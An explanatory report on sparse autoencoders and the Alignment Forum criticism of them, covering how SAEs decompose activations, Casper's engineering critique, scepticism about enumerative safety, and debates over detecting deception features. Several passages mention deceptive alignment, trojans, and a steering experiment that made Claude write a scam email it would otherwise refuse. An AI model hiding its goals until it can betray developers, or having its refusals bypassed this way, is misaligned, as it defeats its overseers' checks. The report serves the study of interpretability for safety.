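# Criticism of Sparse Autoencoders by Interpretability Researchers on the Alignment Forum

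## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it meant to do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts people can read. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Developers of language models design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, which they mostly do not understand. Many people who work on AI safety want to understand these mechanisms, because a model could pass every behavioural test and still have an internal flaw. SAEs entered the field in late 2022 and soon dominated it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still ranked the family of methods that includes SAEs as the most popular of its kind, but listed many of its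 limitations.

### Why not just read the neurons?

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer after layer, until it can predict the next token. These activations are easy to access. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a lay summary of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

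Single neurons rarely respond to only one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. You learn very little about what the model is doing from knowing that one of them is active.

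The explanation that most influenced SAE research was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a property or concept that the model represents, and a direction is a particular mix of neurons (a lot of one, a little of another, minus some of a third). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen. A tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions, where only two directions can be at right angles. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarer, it stored more of them at overlapping angles, and when they were rare enough, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

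Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a network can filter out small amounts of interference with a ReLU, a standard operation that replaces every negative number with zero. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so a real model could in principle store far more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, and other researchers have since challenged the hypothesis.

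Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts and the model gives their tokens equal probability, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team had hoped to build models without superposition, but this argument and a series of failed attempts persuaded them to take ordinary models apart after training instead.

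### From activation to latents and back

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, then it should be possible to recover the set from enough activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is based on this reasoning, which makes finding the directions a case of sparse dictionary learning, a problem researchers had studied since the 1990s.

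An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes in an activation and computes a strength for each of a very large number of units, the latents. For each latent it multiplies the activation's numbers by a set of learned weights, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, so that a negative result becomes zero and the latent stays off. The second layer, the decoder, goes the other way. Each latent has one direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the latents' strengths. If latent $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ (of length one), and $b$ is a learned constant, the rebuilt activation is

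$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Many papers, including Anthropic's, also call the latents "features". Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the two terms because "feature" already has several meanings. The distinction matters for the rest of this report because people disagree about whether a latent matches anything the model itself represents.

Take an activation of only three numbers, $x = (1.3,\ 1.6,\ 0.9)$, and an SAE with six latents and $b = 0$.

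| Latent | Direction in the decoder | Strength on this token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0 |

Suppose the encoder's weights for latent 4 are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its constant is −0.06. Then its strength is 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.06 = 2.0. Suppose the weights for latent 1 are (1, −1, 0) with no constant. That gives 1.3 − 1.6 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero. Latents 2, 5 and 6 are also negative and become zero, and latent 3 has a strength of 0.9. The decoder then adds 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) and gets (1.2, 1.6, 0.9), which is close to the original. The missing 0.1 in the first number is the reconstruction error, which critics later raised as a separate objection.

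Nobody sets these weights by hand. Training adjusts them, over billions of activations in the larger projects, to make the following quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss in the example is 0.01 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.30. The SAE could have rebuilt the activation perfectly from latents 1, 2 and 3, at strengths 1.3, 1.6 and 0.9, but then the loss would be 0 + 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.38. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward using two latents with a small error instead of three with none. In the two-latent version, turning latent 3 down from 0.9 to 0.85 lowers the loss further, to 0.2975, even though it makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers call this side effect shrinkage,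 and several later SAE designs were made mainly to remove it.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60 on GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They found it useful to think of the decoder layer as a dictionary and the encoder layer as a quick but rather weak way of looking things up in it. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for dictionary entries improves the reconstructions.

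Bricken and colleagues chose a weak method for two reasons. First, an SAE can handle very large amounts of data, in their case eight billion activations. Second, a stronger algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model can't use. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so the model can plausibly pick out whatever the encoder can.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher collects the passages of text that activate it most strongly, often the top twenty, and looks for what they have in common. When there are millions of latents, people cannot name them all by hand, so they use a language model. The model proposes an explanation based on some passages, then uses it to predict how active the latent will be on others. The accuracy of these predictions is the explanation's score. Google DeepMind's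 team considered this method useful but warned that it may introduce systematic biases. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, still describe the cost of detailed explanations as prohibitive.

A latent's top examples can make it look more specific than it is. One of the best-studied latents in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. The latent also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix meaning "the", on which a different latent is active instead. Bricken and colleagues chose this example because they could test it against the Unicode character set, but most concepts can't be checked this way.

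### Four different hopes

People who worked on SAEs in 2023 and 2024 had several goals for them, and a result showing that SAEs fail at one may not apply to another.

One goal was a complete decomposition. Bricken and colleagues required that the latents together account for a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the model's performance. Taken to its limit, this would mean describing nearly everything a model computes in terms of latents.

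Researchers also hoped that latents would match crisp human concepts. A person should be able to state when a latent is active, and changing its strength should alter the model's behaviour in a way that fits the description. An SAE can do well on this and badly on completeness if the latents it finds are clear but many are missing, and the reverse is also possible. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really made of such parts or the parts are just a convenient description.

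SAEs were also meant to help with discovery. An SAE needs no labels, so it might find concepts that nobody thought to search for. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, makes the case for this approach in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He argues that people who look for a particular thing in a network tend to find evidence of it even when they are wrong. His example is a vision model that recognises dogs. A layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes already contains enough information to predict a dog's head, so a classifier trained to find a "dog head detector" there will succeed, although the model has not built one yet.

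The most ambitious hope is enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features, checking the list for dangerous ones, and concluding that the model is safe if there are none. Elhage and colleagues sketched the idea in 2022. They wanted to make claims about *all* of a network's parts, because only such claims could rule out a behaviour or catch problems that nobody had anticipated. They recognized that the simple version would fail. A model that knows about the world has to represent deception, so researchers would have to show that its deception features play no part in certain computations, rather than that it has no such features. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. Enumerative safety requires a complete list, because a feature missing from the list could still be in the model. Discovery doesn't require completeness, since a single surprising latent is useful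 even if the SAE has missed half the model.

### *Scaling Monosemanticity*

*Towards Monosemanticity* had studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, mostly through an SAE with 4,096 latents. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live latents.

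The most famous latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is an example of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one while it runs. Another latent activated on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing its activation up made the model report an error in correct code, and forcing it down made the model predict the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. According to scores from Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, 100 random latents were significantly easier to explain than 100 random neurons.

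Safety researchers were most interested in the latents for deception, flattery, power-seeking, backdoors in code and biological weapons. Some of these also worked for steering: turning up the one for scam emails made the model write a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They also compared latents with simpler directions computed from a handful of labelled examples, and in most cases the simpler directions failed at steering where the latents succeeded. But they tried this in only a few case studies with very little data, and they left open whether the advantage would hold up in practice.

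The team's own results suggested that the SAEs were far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got a latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the data, and the team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion live latents. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding the rest with current methods would take more computing power than training Claude had. Larger SAEs also split concepts more finely. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, scored the paper against his own predictions and was not satisfied.

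### Where the argument took place

Casper published his verdict on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its companion, LessWrong, is a broader discussion site where readers vote and comment on posts. The two sites share posts. Olah's essay, for instance, appears on both under the same identifier. According to LessWrong's topic page, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the first interim report on the method went up there on 13 December 2022, well before the papers that made it famous, and a link to *Towards Monosemanticity* followed within a day of that paper's release.

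Neither site requires real names, and some regular contributors use pseudonyms, but many of the researchers in this dispute sign their posts. Employees of the big laboratories argue there with academics and independent researchers. Olah has answered questions in the comments about how Anthropic decides what is safe to publish. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a batch of unfinished results on the forum, including replications and failures, that had not met its standard for a paper. The team's two main goals then were to scale SAEs to larger models and to understand them better. Two team members, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, wrote in the same batch that they were uncertain how useful this work would be for safety, and that interpretability was not yet much use for practical tasks, unlike training a model on human feedback.

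## What did the engineering critique demand?

Casper had questioned on the forum whether interpretability was useful yet before Conmy and Nanda did. In February 2023, eight months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, he posted *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023) as scasper, the first of twelve parts on the problem. He worked in the field himself. He had co-written a survey of more than 300 interpretability papers, and he later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with many others. SAEs had first appeared on the forum only two months before the series began, and his main criticisms don't involve them, but he and others later judged SAEs by the standard it set.

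Casper argued that a good score on a test set can hide bias, overfitting or deception, so developers need other ways to examine a model. Interpretability tools could help them find problems that nobody had thought to test for. Casper cited a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers, but engineers hardly used the tools that came out of this research. He argued that AI safety is fundamentally an engineering problem, so if interpretability were on track to help, some of its tools should already be helping with real systems. He concluded that interpretability research was not very productive and might stay that way, a claim he called "intentionally baitey".

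### What would count as success?

The second part of the series has a parable about two researchers who try to fix a racially biased classifier. Casper's moral is that a difficult or interesting method deserves no extra credit over an easy one that does the same job. An interpretability tool therefore has to compete with fine-tuning (training the model a little further), filtering the training data, and just asking the model questions. Casper calls ignoring these baselines "grading on a curve."

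He also argued that an explanation isn't shown to be right just because it looks sensible to the person who came up with it. His textbook example of this mistake was an Anthropic experiment in which a team trained a network to be easier to interpret, then measured how easily people could think of explanations for its neurons after reading the passages that activated them most. Researchers name SAE latents in much the same way, so the objection applies to them too. Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts a latent's activity is a stricter test, but an engineer still couldn't learn from a perfect score what the latent is good for.

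Casper wanted tests on engineering tasks, and he listed three. Researchers could use their explanation of a model to predict how the model will handle new and interesting inputs. They could use it to guide an edit to the model's behavior. Or they could replace the model with a simpler, reverse-engineered program.

### The charges and the replies

Casper makes four charges against mechanistic interpretability in Part VI, starting with cherry-picking. Olah and colleagues had put clear pictures on the cover of a 2017 article about feature visualisation, a technique that generates images to activate a chosen neuron. Casper set these beside random outputs of the technique, which were much less clear. A large network has so many neurons and weights that anyone who searches for long enough will find a few that fit a neat explanation. Casper also thought that highlighting the best results pushes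 a field toward methods that do well in the best case, while safety depends on the average and worst cases.

Casper's second charge was that researchers had mostly studied toy tasks, explaining how small networks do things that a person could program by hand, such as simple arithmetic. People use neural networks for problems that they *can't* program by hand, so he did not expect dangerous failures in advanced systems to have such simple mechanisms. His third charge, poor scalability, follows from this. The hard part is thinking of a hypothesis about what the network is doing, and experts were doing that themselves, slowly, on problems chosen to be easy. He argued that automating this step was the only kind of mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise.

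Casper's last criticism was that he knew of no case where mechanistic work had produced a competitive tool for a real problem, though he granted that some of its explanations were thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. He also warned against being impressed when researchers find a part of a network that can do a task by itself. If you take a network with random weights and delete the weights that hurt its performance on a task, you can end up with a piece that does the task, but that doesn't mean the original network was doing it.

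In part V, Casper accused the safety community of insularity. Other researchers had been publishing on "entanglement" in neural networks since 2012, and a 2016 paper on word meanings had already used the words "polysemous" and "superposition". He said the safety community then built its own literature on polysemantic neurons and superposition with too little reference to this earlier work. Its members also advised newcomers to skip most of the reading and start a project. In part XII, the series summary, he repeated that mechanistic tools are not uniquely important for safety. People most wanted them for dealing with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it gets a chance to betray its developers. Casper considered this nearly the same technical problem as finding a trojan, a bad behaviour planted in a model and set off by a rare trigger. Other methods also work on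 trojans, and AI can go wrong in many ways that involve no deception.

Part V annoyed some readers. One strongly downvoted it because reinventing an idea can be productive, since nobody absorbs everything already known. Another said that groups often study the same thing under different names, and asked for a specific result that the safety community had claimed as new when someone else already had it. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive, but still believed that here it had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He had a stronger reply to a commenter who pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that solve real ones. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of research in this style showed no clear trend toward it.

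The reply that matters most for SAEs came under part I, from Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He suggested some reasons why sound research might not have produced useful tools yet. Researchers might have a clear plan and still be building a missing component, or they might just have a rough feeling that this sort of work has to help. He thought the rough feeling was very common and was somewhat worried that it led people to allocate resources badly. When Casper asked for an example of a clear plan, Nanda and another commenter, LawrenceC, both named Anthropic's work on superposition, because superposition would block attempts to understand real language models until somebody solved it.

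SAEs were supposed to be that missing component, and they do address some of Casper's criticisms. Training finds the latents without an expert's hypothesis, and a language model can label them. By May 2024 the method worked on a commercial model, which resolved the objections about scale and toy models but not those about cherry-picking and the lack of useful results.

### Two more sceptical texts

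In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) broadened the critique in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He went through Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them. He had begun by rereading Casper's series and shared Casper's complaint about grading on a curve. That summer, other researchers had found strings of text that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots, without interpreting the models' internals. If interpretability researchers had done the same thing by studying internals, he wrote, the safety community would probably have gone wild.

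Casper had asked for better evidence that interpretability was useful. Charbel-Raphaël argued that even if it worked, other methods could probably do whatever you wanted from it better. He guessed that if DeepMind announced tomorrow that it had caught a model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would have caught it. He also worried that interpretability was drawing people away from other work. At one training programme for AI safety researchers, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability.

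His most confident argument was against enumerative safety, and he applied it to Anthropic's dictionary learning before the first big SAE paper came out. If part of a network responds to guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a dangerous gun. He argued that features are like atoms, and you can't judge an assembly of atoms by inspecting them one at a time. The properties that make a model dangerous, such as being able to hack, involve many ordinary features working together, and removing those features would make the model worse at everything else. He added that researchers still had no agreed definition of a feature, and that years of automatic labelling in vision models had not changed how people make those models safer. A complete SAE would solve only some of these problems, because the argument about atoms would apply even if every latent matched a feature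 perfectly.

Richard Ngo, who wrote the top reply, strongly disagreed. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that nobody could have described beforehand. He compared it to asking Galileo to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Ngo saw interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought that was reason enough to pursue it, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this proves too much, since anyone could say it about any research. Ngo replied that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality, and that interpretability has them. A later post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, calls Charbel-Raphaël's case largely good and well argued but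 rejects his conclusion.

Ngo's argument is a good reason for some people to do the research, but a weaker reason to present it as safety work with a known route to impact. Much of the sceptics' objection was to presenting it that way.

Greenblatt had been planning a similar post but dropped the idea when Charbel-Raphaël's came out. Instead, he and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, debated Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (December 2023), with Oliver Habryka moderating. Nanda conceded at the start that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. The two sides disagreed about how good an explanation has to be before it becomes useful.

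One way to measure an explanation is to replace part of a model with the explanation's predictions, run the model, and see how much of its performance remains. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small that seemed to stop the model from repeating words. That account explained 77% of what the component contributed, and a more specific version explained 30–40%. The sceptics wanted "many nines". Greenblatt estimated that large models would require about 99%, because much of next-token prediction is easy and even GPT-2 Small gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this kind of scale. By his rough numbers, which he said he should double-check, an explanation that preserved less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave something like GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserved 90% might therefore cover only what weaker, less worrying models can also do.

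Nanda called this compelling, and it made him doubt that anything could reach the bar, because he expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways. But he thought the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might lie in a few crucial places, where one gets something right and the other gets it wrong, and which researchers could target. The sceptics proposed a test, which was to take a task that small models can't do and explain 80% of a large model's advantage on it. They predicted that he would fail, and he wasn't very optimistic either. He was already pessimistic about enumerative safety, which he thought would need something like 99.9%.

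Habryka suggested a less demanding use for interpretability. If you ask a model an innocuous question and all the neurons for murder and deception activate, you have learned something, even if you still don't understand most of the model. The sceptics replied that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, would do this better and wouldn't need an autoencoder. Later experiments made almost exactly this comparison.

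*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* ends without agreement, but Greenblatt clearly asked researchers to eventually try other methods too and compare them with interpretability. On that condition, he was happy to support interpretability while it was still behind. Nanda's expectations came down over the next two years. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the change as going from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

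### Ten predictions about one paper

Casper's series had criticised existing work. On 5 May 2024, he turned to future work and listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do, with a probability for each. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month. The full wording of his list is on Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a betting market that resolved to "no" a year later.

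| | What the paper might do | Probability | What it would have to beat | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people look at what activates latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | – | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked latents up or down to check what they do | 95% | – | Yes | +0.05 |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | – | Yes | +0.20 |
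| 4 | Fine-tune the model through the SAE's latents | 20% | LoRA, a standard cheap way to fine-tune | No | −0.20 |
| 5 | Use the SAE to strip out abilities that its training data never called on | 20% | A non-sparse autoencoder; training a copy of the model | No | −0.20 |
| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | Screening the data | No | −0.25 |
| 7 | Find and fix a new fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | – | No | −0.05 |
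| 8 | Detect unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | A non-sparse autoencoder | No | −0.15 |
| 9 | Train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | – | No | −0.10 |
| 10 | Make edits that nobody had picked to suit the SAE | 5% | Existing editing methods | No | −0.05 |

Item 5 relies on a limit of SAEs, which learn to rebuild only the kinds of activation they see in training. A model forced to run on the rebuilt activations might lose harmful abilities that never came up in the SAE's training, such as giving bomb-making instructions after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards). Casper thought this would be useful but wouldn't count as interpretation, since nobody would need to understand a single latent. He said the same about item 4.

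By his own judgement, which he published in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day the paper came out, Anthropic had done the first three and none of the rest. Everything he had rated above 50% happened and everything he had rated below 50% did not, so the forecast was a good one. To score the paper, he gave it $1-p$ points for each thing it did and took away $p$ points for each thing it did not, where $p$ is the probability he had assigned. This is the same as subtracting the expected number of achievements from the actual number:

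$$3 - (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the score of −0.74 alone is weak support for that. If the ten items were independent, the variance of the score would be the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the list, which is about 1.04, and the standard deviation would be about 1.0, so −0.74 is well within the ordinary range. By Casper's own probabilities, the paper had a one in three chance of doing none of the last seven things. The items probably weren't independent, because a team that cared about beating baselines might have done several of them at once. That would increase the variance and make a shortfall of this size less surprising.

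The missing items are better evidence. Casper had said in advance that the first three had all been done before in the literature, and that none of them would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. The items that could have shown this were all among the other seven. The list therefore supports the narrow claim that Anthropic had scaled up the method but had not yet shown that it beats the alternatives at anything an engineer needs. Whether SAEs could do so was still an open question because, judging from the paper, Anthropic had not run most of these experiments.

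A commenter asked whether steering wasn't already a practical task, since Anthropic had changed Claude's behaviour by turning latents up and down. Casper liked those experiments and had given the paper credit for item 3 because of them. But he said the team had searched under a streetlight, looking at which latents were there and then showing off what they could do. He wanted somebody to start with a fixed list of edits, such as the ones in an existing paper on model editing, and then try to make them with an SAE. He also wanted a comparison with the many other ways to change a model's behaviour, though he admitted that a fair one would be hard to set up because an SAE takes a lot of computing power before the first edit.

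Another commenter noted that the paper briefly compares SAEs with other methods in an appendix, but agreed that it needed benchmarks. For instance, the team could have checked whether turning down the latents for sycophancy improves scores on existing sycophancy tests. This commenter had also looked through examples for the latent about AI as an existential threat, and found that some passages clearly on the topic barely activated it. If this is common, an SAE would be poor at detecting dangerous thoughts, because any threshold above zero would miss some of them. The commenter acknowledged that this was only one latent and a few picked examples.

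### Was it safety washing?

*EIS XIII* is better known for its accusation against Anthropic than for its arithmetic. Casper wrote that he was starting to wonder whether the company's interpretability agenda was practical safety work or was better explained as "safety washing". By this he meant research that earns a company credit for safety with the press and governments without making anything much safer. Charbel-Raphaël had raised a similar worry about the big laboratories the year before.

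Casper's evidence was mostly about presentation. He called the paper's experiments brilliant, but thought broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" oversold the results. The paper left out earlier work showing how the examples that activate a neuron most can mislead people about what it does. Peer review might have caught this, but Anthropic doesn't submit its papers for it. Each release also came with many posts from staff, and this one with an article in *The New York Times*. He said the team had known about the engineering critique for some time and kept publishing demonstrations anyway.

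He also argued that the publicity had done harm, citing a policy memo in which somebody dismissed worries about AI safety because interpretability was supposedly solved. Commenters traced it to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The firm had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and the same claim appeared in a letter to President Biden whose signatories included Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and John Carmack.

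This example was weak. Commenters pointed out that Anthropic had never said anything like it. Olah had told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, and the paper itself states that it's unclear whether its measures capture what matters. One commenter concluded that the investors were lying to governments, not that Anthropic's hype had misled them. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that the claim was false. The timing also weakens the example, since Casper cited the memo on the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* was released, so the memo can only have drawn on older work. Casper called the objections "basically fair", but still expected that broad claims like the one he had quoted contribute to such misconceptions. Another commenter thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write in ways that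 are harder to misuse, but wasn't sure it would be worth it. Two months later Olah published a list of open problems called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to present the field as finished.

Other commenters defended the paper itself. One argued that before it came out, you could reasonably have expected SAEs to work either better or worse on large models, and it was important to find out which. Outsiders could run many of the experiments on Casper's list, the commenter said, but only Anthropic could train an SAE on Claude. The commenter added that Casper's complaint would become more convincing if another year passed without a serious evaluation from the company.

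A more critical commenter thought the work was useful but systematically overrated, and thought Anthropic could do something about that. The most defensible part of this criticism is that hype is especially bad in a field that exists to catch subtle and dangerous failures.

### Five tiers of rigour

By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful. In part XIV, which asks whether mechanistic interpretability is about to become practically useful, he sorts research into five tiers.

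| Tier | What the researchers do | Casper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Look at results and assert an interpretation | Much of the work he had criticised in 2023 |
| 2. Basic science | Use an interpretation to make a simple prediction, and confirm it | – |
| 3. Streetlight or toy demos | Do a useful type of task, but in a toy or hand-picked setting | The Golden Gate Bridge version of Claude |
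| 4. Useful engineering | Do a useful task as well as or better than other methods can | Chess concepts from AlphaZero, barely |
| 5. Net safety benefit | Show that the tool reduces risk more than it advances AI capabilities | None |

Casper put several recent projects high in tier 3, among them a method by Marks and colleagues for removing a gender bias with an SAE. His one example in tier 4 used AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, rather than a language model. Schut and colleagues had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to skilled chess players, who got better at chess, which would be hard to do any other way. Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, had suggested to Casper that a fine-tuning method inspired by interpretability also belonged in tier 4, but Casper wasn't convinced, because the method had taken only its general idea from interpretability and no specific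 finding about a model. The disagreement about the field's achievements continued. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that success stories were multiplying fast while researchers still met with anything from scepticism to dismissal.

Tier 5 is stricter than Casper's original standard. A tool can be excellent engineering and still be bad for safety if companies mainly use it to build stronger models. He expected interpretability to help defenders more, since removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one, but he had little confidence that companies would use it only for good.

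He then made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each now required a fair comparison with suitable baselines. He gave 60% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, up from 25% for a very similar prediction in May. He gave 20% each to finding new inputs that break the model and to detecting anomalies. Three items got 15% each: fixing a harmful behaviour that was clearly absent from the training data, fine-tuning through the latents, and making arbitrary edits. He gave 10% each to attacks or training on the latents and to using an SAE to protect a model against harmful behaviours it had never seen.

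Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to the set-up. He said that if his colleagues got a good result on any one of the eight, they would probably write a paper about just that. They might also publish a negative result, some basic science, or a practical use that wasn't on the list. The contents of "the next paper" depend on what a team considers a publishable unit, which has little to do with how good SAEs are. Shah thought the eight probabilities should add up to well under 100%, and recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date rather than in the next paper.

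Casper's probabilities for what the next SAE paper would achieve added up to 165%. When Shah objected that this was too much to expect of one paper, Casper replied that 1.65 achievements didn't seem crazy to him, and another commenter defended the figure by saying he obviously meant the next *big* paper. But if the items were independent, his numbers would imply an 87% chance that the very next paper would beat a baseline in at least one of the ways he listed, though by his own account no SAE paper from the companies he was discussing had yet done so. Shah's objection also applies to the test in May. Anthropic's paper was about whether the method scales, and Casper marked it down partly for lacking results that would have belonged in separate papers. He eventually gave some ground, promising not to complain too much if the next paper did only one thing on his list and did it really well.

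## Do models have one true set of features?

While Casper focused on what SAEs could be used for, Lewis Smith, who spent much of his time at Google DeepMind working on them, asked in August 2024 whether the things they are meant to find exist. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), which he wrote for himself and not for his team, objects to a belief that he thought much of the field acted on but almost nobody had spelled out.

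### Some features, or all of them?

Interpretability researchers often say that networks represent features as directions. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought there was plenty of evidence for the weak claim, and later gave the Golden Gate Bridge version of Claude as an example. He considered the strong claim much more speculative.

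The strong feature hypothesis turns the strong claim into a complete account of a model, in which everything the model computes breaks down into features that are directions. Smith thought much SAE research also assumed that each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the model. If both assumptions hold, a long enough list of labelled latents fully describes the model. Enumerative safety depends on something like this being true.

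Each good latent is evidence that one more feature is a direction, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the model. SAEs are poorly suited to testing whether the rest also consists of directions, because they turn every activation into a list of directions and strengths regardless of how the model works. Smith warned against collecting examples that fit a theory and then treating them as typical.

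He also thought that a common argument for bigger SAEs depended on the strong claim. Templeton and colleagues had taken the lack of latents for some London boroughs as a sign that many features were still missing. That follows if a model can store knowledge of something only by having a direction for it. If models can store knowledge in other ways, a larger SAE might never learn latents for the missing boroughs, or might learn ones that don't match anything the model uses.

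Smith suspected that few researchers would defend the whole hypothesis if they saw it written out, but he denied that he was attacking a straw man. He argued that people can hold a view without noticing, like materialists whose opinions about consciousness only make sense if dualism is true. He also couldn't see how to read a figure that Olah and colleagues had published the month before except as reflecting the hypothesis.

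### What counts as one meaning?

"Dog" can be seen as one simple concept or as a combination of breeds. Smith asked whether a model should have a direction for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both, and which concept is simpler. He doubted that the world is already divided into simple concepts for a model to copy.

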